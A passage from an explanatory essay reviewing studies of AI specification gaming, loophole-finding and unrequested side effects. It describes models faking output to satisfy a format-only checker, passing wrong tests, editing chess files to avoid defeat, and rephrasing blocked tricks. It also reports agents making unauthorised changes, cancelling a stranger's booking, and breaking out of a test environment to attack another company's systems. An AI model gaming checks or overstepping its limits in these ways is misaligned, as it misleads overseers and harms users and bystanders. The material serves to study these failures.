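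| Sales | Logging invalid sales to reach a quota | Rule-breaking |
| Coding, easy and hard | Passing every test, including an incorrect one | Loophole |
| Exam question | Giving a wrong answer that the grader is known to reward | Loophole |
| Choice of action | Taking a bad action because it brings a high reward | None of the three, since the prompt offered the bad action openly |

The clearest loophole is in the data-entry case. The agent has to complete a set of tasks and save the results in a file, but the file describing one task is empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this, read the program that would check its work, saw that it tested only for the right format, and made up a summary in that format.

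Every leading model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested sometimes gamed in most of the settings. Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The models in this study and in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

Companies train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and coding problems where a program can check the answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after such training. In every pair the trained model gamed more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Optimising for a checkable score therefore seems to make models more inclined to game other scores, as we would expect from the argument about planners. But part of the increase may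 have arisen because the models without this training sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to game it.

Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning led to less gaming.

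As in *ImpossibleBench*, giving agents a way out of impossible tasks helped in some cases. When agents were told to skip any task they couldn't do, the rate of invented summaries fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. The same approach worked less well in the coding settings. Forbidding the specific trick nearly eliminated false sales but made only a modest difference to coding. The paper adds that designers of a real system wouldn't know every trick in advance, which is the same problem as with the unlisted vases.

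The best-known experiment of this kind is a 2025 chess study by Palisade Research. According to a second-hand description in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models that were losing to a strong chess program often edited the game files to avoid defeat. This exploited a loophole if the models were told only to win, but it broke the rules if they were told to win by playing chess.

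### Loopholes in laws and contracts

Researchers at King's College London and their co-authors studied a closer parallel to the patched tea robot. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes 72 simulated rule systems, each with a role, a set of regulations and a table of points. In one, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on a flight and 50 points for arriving. For 32 systems, the researchers took real rules that had loopholes and removed the amendments that later closed them. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those same loopholes to invented worlds.

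In the experiment, one model writes plans in ordinary language, and a second model works out each plan's outcome and score. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring plans more likely. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a new rule against it to the first model's instructions. Plans that break an added rule score nothing, so the training rewards plans that follow the letter of the rules.

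Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but on average its plans matched 61.25% of the historical amendments. One plan for the traveller matched nine of the ten amendments in that system. It included hidden-city ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover. The plan called for hand luggage only, because checked bags would go on to the final destination.

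This is loophole-finding in the strict sense, but the training contributed less than the headline result suggests. The same number of plans sampled from the untrained model matched 53.75% of the amendments. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one, at 60.60% against 52.10%. A model trained only on the historical rules also did better there than one trained directly on the invented worlds. The historical loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have remembered some instead of discovering them.

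In the experiment, the loophole gets the traveller the cheap flight they want but defeats the purpose of the airline's rules. The tea case differs because the same person asks for the tea and sets the limit on change, so a robot that exploits the limit is acting against the person it works for.

Liu and colleagues also multiplied all the deductions in their tables of points, such as 100 points for having an account suspended, by a factor λ between 0 and 20. Higher values delayed the first loophole but hardly changed the share of historical loopholes that the model eventually found. This resembles the tea robot, which went on stealing until the penalty was very high. But the result is an analogy and not a test of impact penalties, because these deductions apply to bad outcomes rather than to change in general, and avoiding suspension is what the deduction was meant to encourage.

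The added rules provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues ran the loop for 100 rounds instead of ten in five systems. In the drug-patent system, the model found 64 different loopholes, and the system added 58 rules. Later plans often kept the same trick but described it in terms that complied with the new rules. Arbital predicted this behaviour under the name "nearest unblocked strategy". It happened partly because many of the rules addressed only the visible form of a trick and left its mechanism alone.

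Other defences did little. Lowering the randomness of the model's output reduced the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57% in the three systems where this was tried, and other changes to the training made less difference. The model flagged only 37% of its own loopholes when asked to criticise its plans. Models often refused direct requests for loopholes, but almost never refused requests to earn as many points as possible. Four smaller models found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes after the same training.

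The model wrote plans but never carried them out, and language models simulated the consequences and judged whether a plan matched an amendment. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage.

### Damage that nobody mentioned

Agents that never look for loopholes can still make changes their users didn't ask for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures this with SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of permitted changes, and any other change counts as collateral damage, much as under Turner's whitelisting. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on the related internal ticket.

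Across 11 models from early 2026 or earlier, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. It had little to do with how often a model completed its tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both succeeded about 88% of the time, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Damage was about twice as common when the relevant item belonged to a series or had related records in another program.

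The paper's headline finding is that 12.8% of successful runs caused collateral damage, but about three quarters of the damaging runs come from 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two with the same subject. The instructions told agents to ask in such cases, so an agent that guesses breaks a rule. These tasks also have no goal to meet, so every run counts as successful. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs made an unauthorised change, which is the better estimate of how often an agent finishes an office job and leaves behind damage that nobody mentioned.

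Even this result depends on what counts as damage. Three people checked a sample of changes without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with the verdict on 72 of the 78 changes where they reached a clear majority, but they remained divided about others. Some employers would welcome the extra comment on the ticket. When the researchers counted only changes visible outside the workplace, the overall rate fell from 15.2% to 7.6%.

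In a follow-up with 115 tasks, a policy of asking for permission before making changes reduced collateral damage by 52–71% for three models, but it also lowered the share of tasks they completed by 13–17 percentage points.

A simpler way to find unrequested changes is to give agents tasks that require no changes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares an agent that types commands with one that uses a fixed set of tools. On tasks that only involved looking something up, the agent that typed commands tried to change records on 9 of 465 tasks, and the agent with fixed tools did so on 2 of 466. According to the paper, side effects are likely to matter more in systems where one change sets off others, but its tasks didn't include such systems.

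Testers, like designers, have trouble listing what could go wrong. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), agents add items to a shopping cart or sign up for services that nobody requested, and people writing a scoring guide before the task often can't anticipate these actions. The paper recommends separately checking everything the agent did.

It also matters whether the damage was an accident. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) distinguishes an agent that understands its task but clicks the wrong button from one that works towards a harmful result after a harmless request. Better accuracy would fix the first agent but might make the second more dangerous. SABench doesn't distinguish them because it records which changes an agent made but not why.

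### Reported incidents

Cases outside controlled studies are harder to classify because accounts rarely include the agent's full instructions. An article from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a user who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The gym's software displayed limits on how far ahead people could book but didn't enforce them, and the assistant booked beyond the limit. When the user later asked to be moved up a waiting list, the assistant cancelled someone else's reservation.

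The early booking exploited a loophole in the software, which didn't enforce the rule on the screen, though the gym would probably call this rule-breaking. Cancelling the reservation gave the user what they had asked for but took a place from a stranger, a harm the request hadn't mentioned. An impact penalty that covered other people's bookings would have discouraged this. The article names neither the assistant nor the user, so the case is a useful illustration but little evidence of how common such behaviour is.

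In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of the company Hugging Face. CSIRO also describes this as specification gaming, although it looks more like rule-breaking. In a separate case, Anthropic's testers told agents they were in a simulation but had mistakenly given them access to real systems. One model noticed signs that it might be on the open internet, reasoned that this could still be part of the exercise, and continued its attack. It was following its instructions under a false description of its environment, so the damage came from the testers' mistake and the model's failure to act on what it had noticed.

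### Has anyone trained such an agent with an impact penalty?

Apparently no published work shows today's AI systems gaming a constraint of this kind. The agents in the SafeLife and grid-world experiments trained with an impact penalty, but they were not language models. None of the language-model agents described above lost points for changing the world as such, so we can't tell from these studies whether a penalty would make them more careful or lead them to game it.

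The closest existing system is Overman and Bayati's, which applies its version of the AUP penalty only when choosing between an agent's proposed actions. In their main test, an agent proposed three repairs for each of 300 software faults, and about half the time the most thorough repair contained a security hole that the experimenters had secretly told the agent to insert. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a compromised repair for 5.0% of the faults, compared with 55.0% when it always took the most thorough one. The share of faults it fixed fell from 29.0% to 14.3%.

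The agent trained without the penalty, so it had no opportunity to learn how to keep the penalty low while still getting its way. A tea robot that trained with the penalty for months would have that opportunity.
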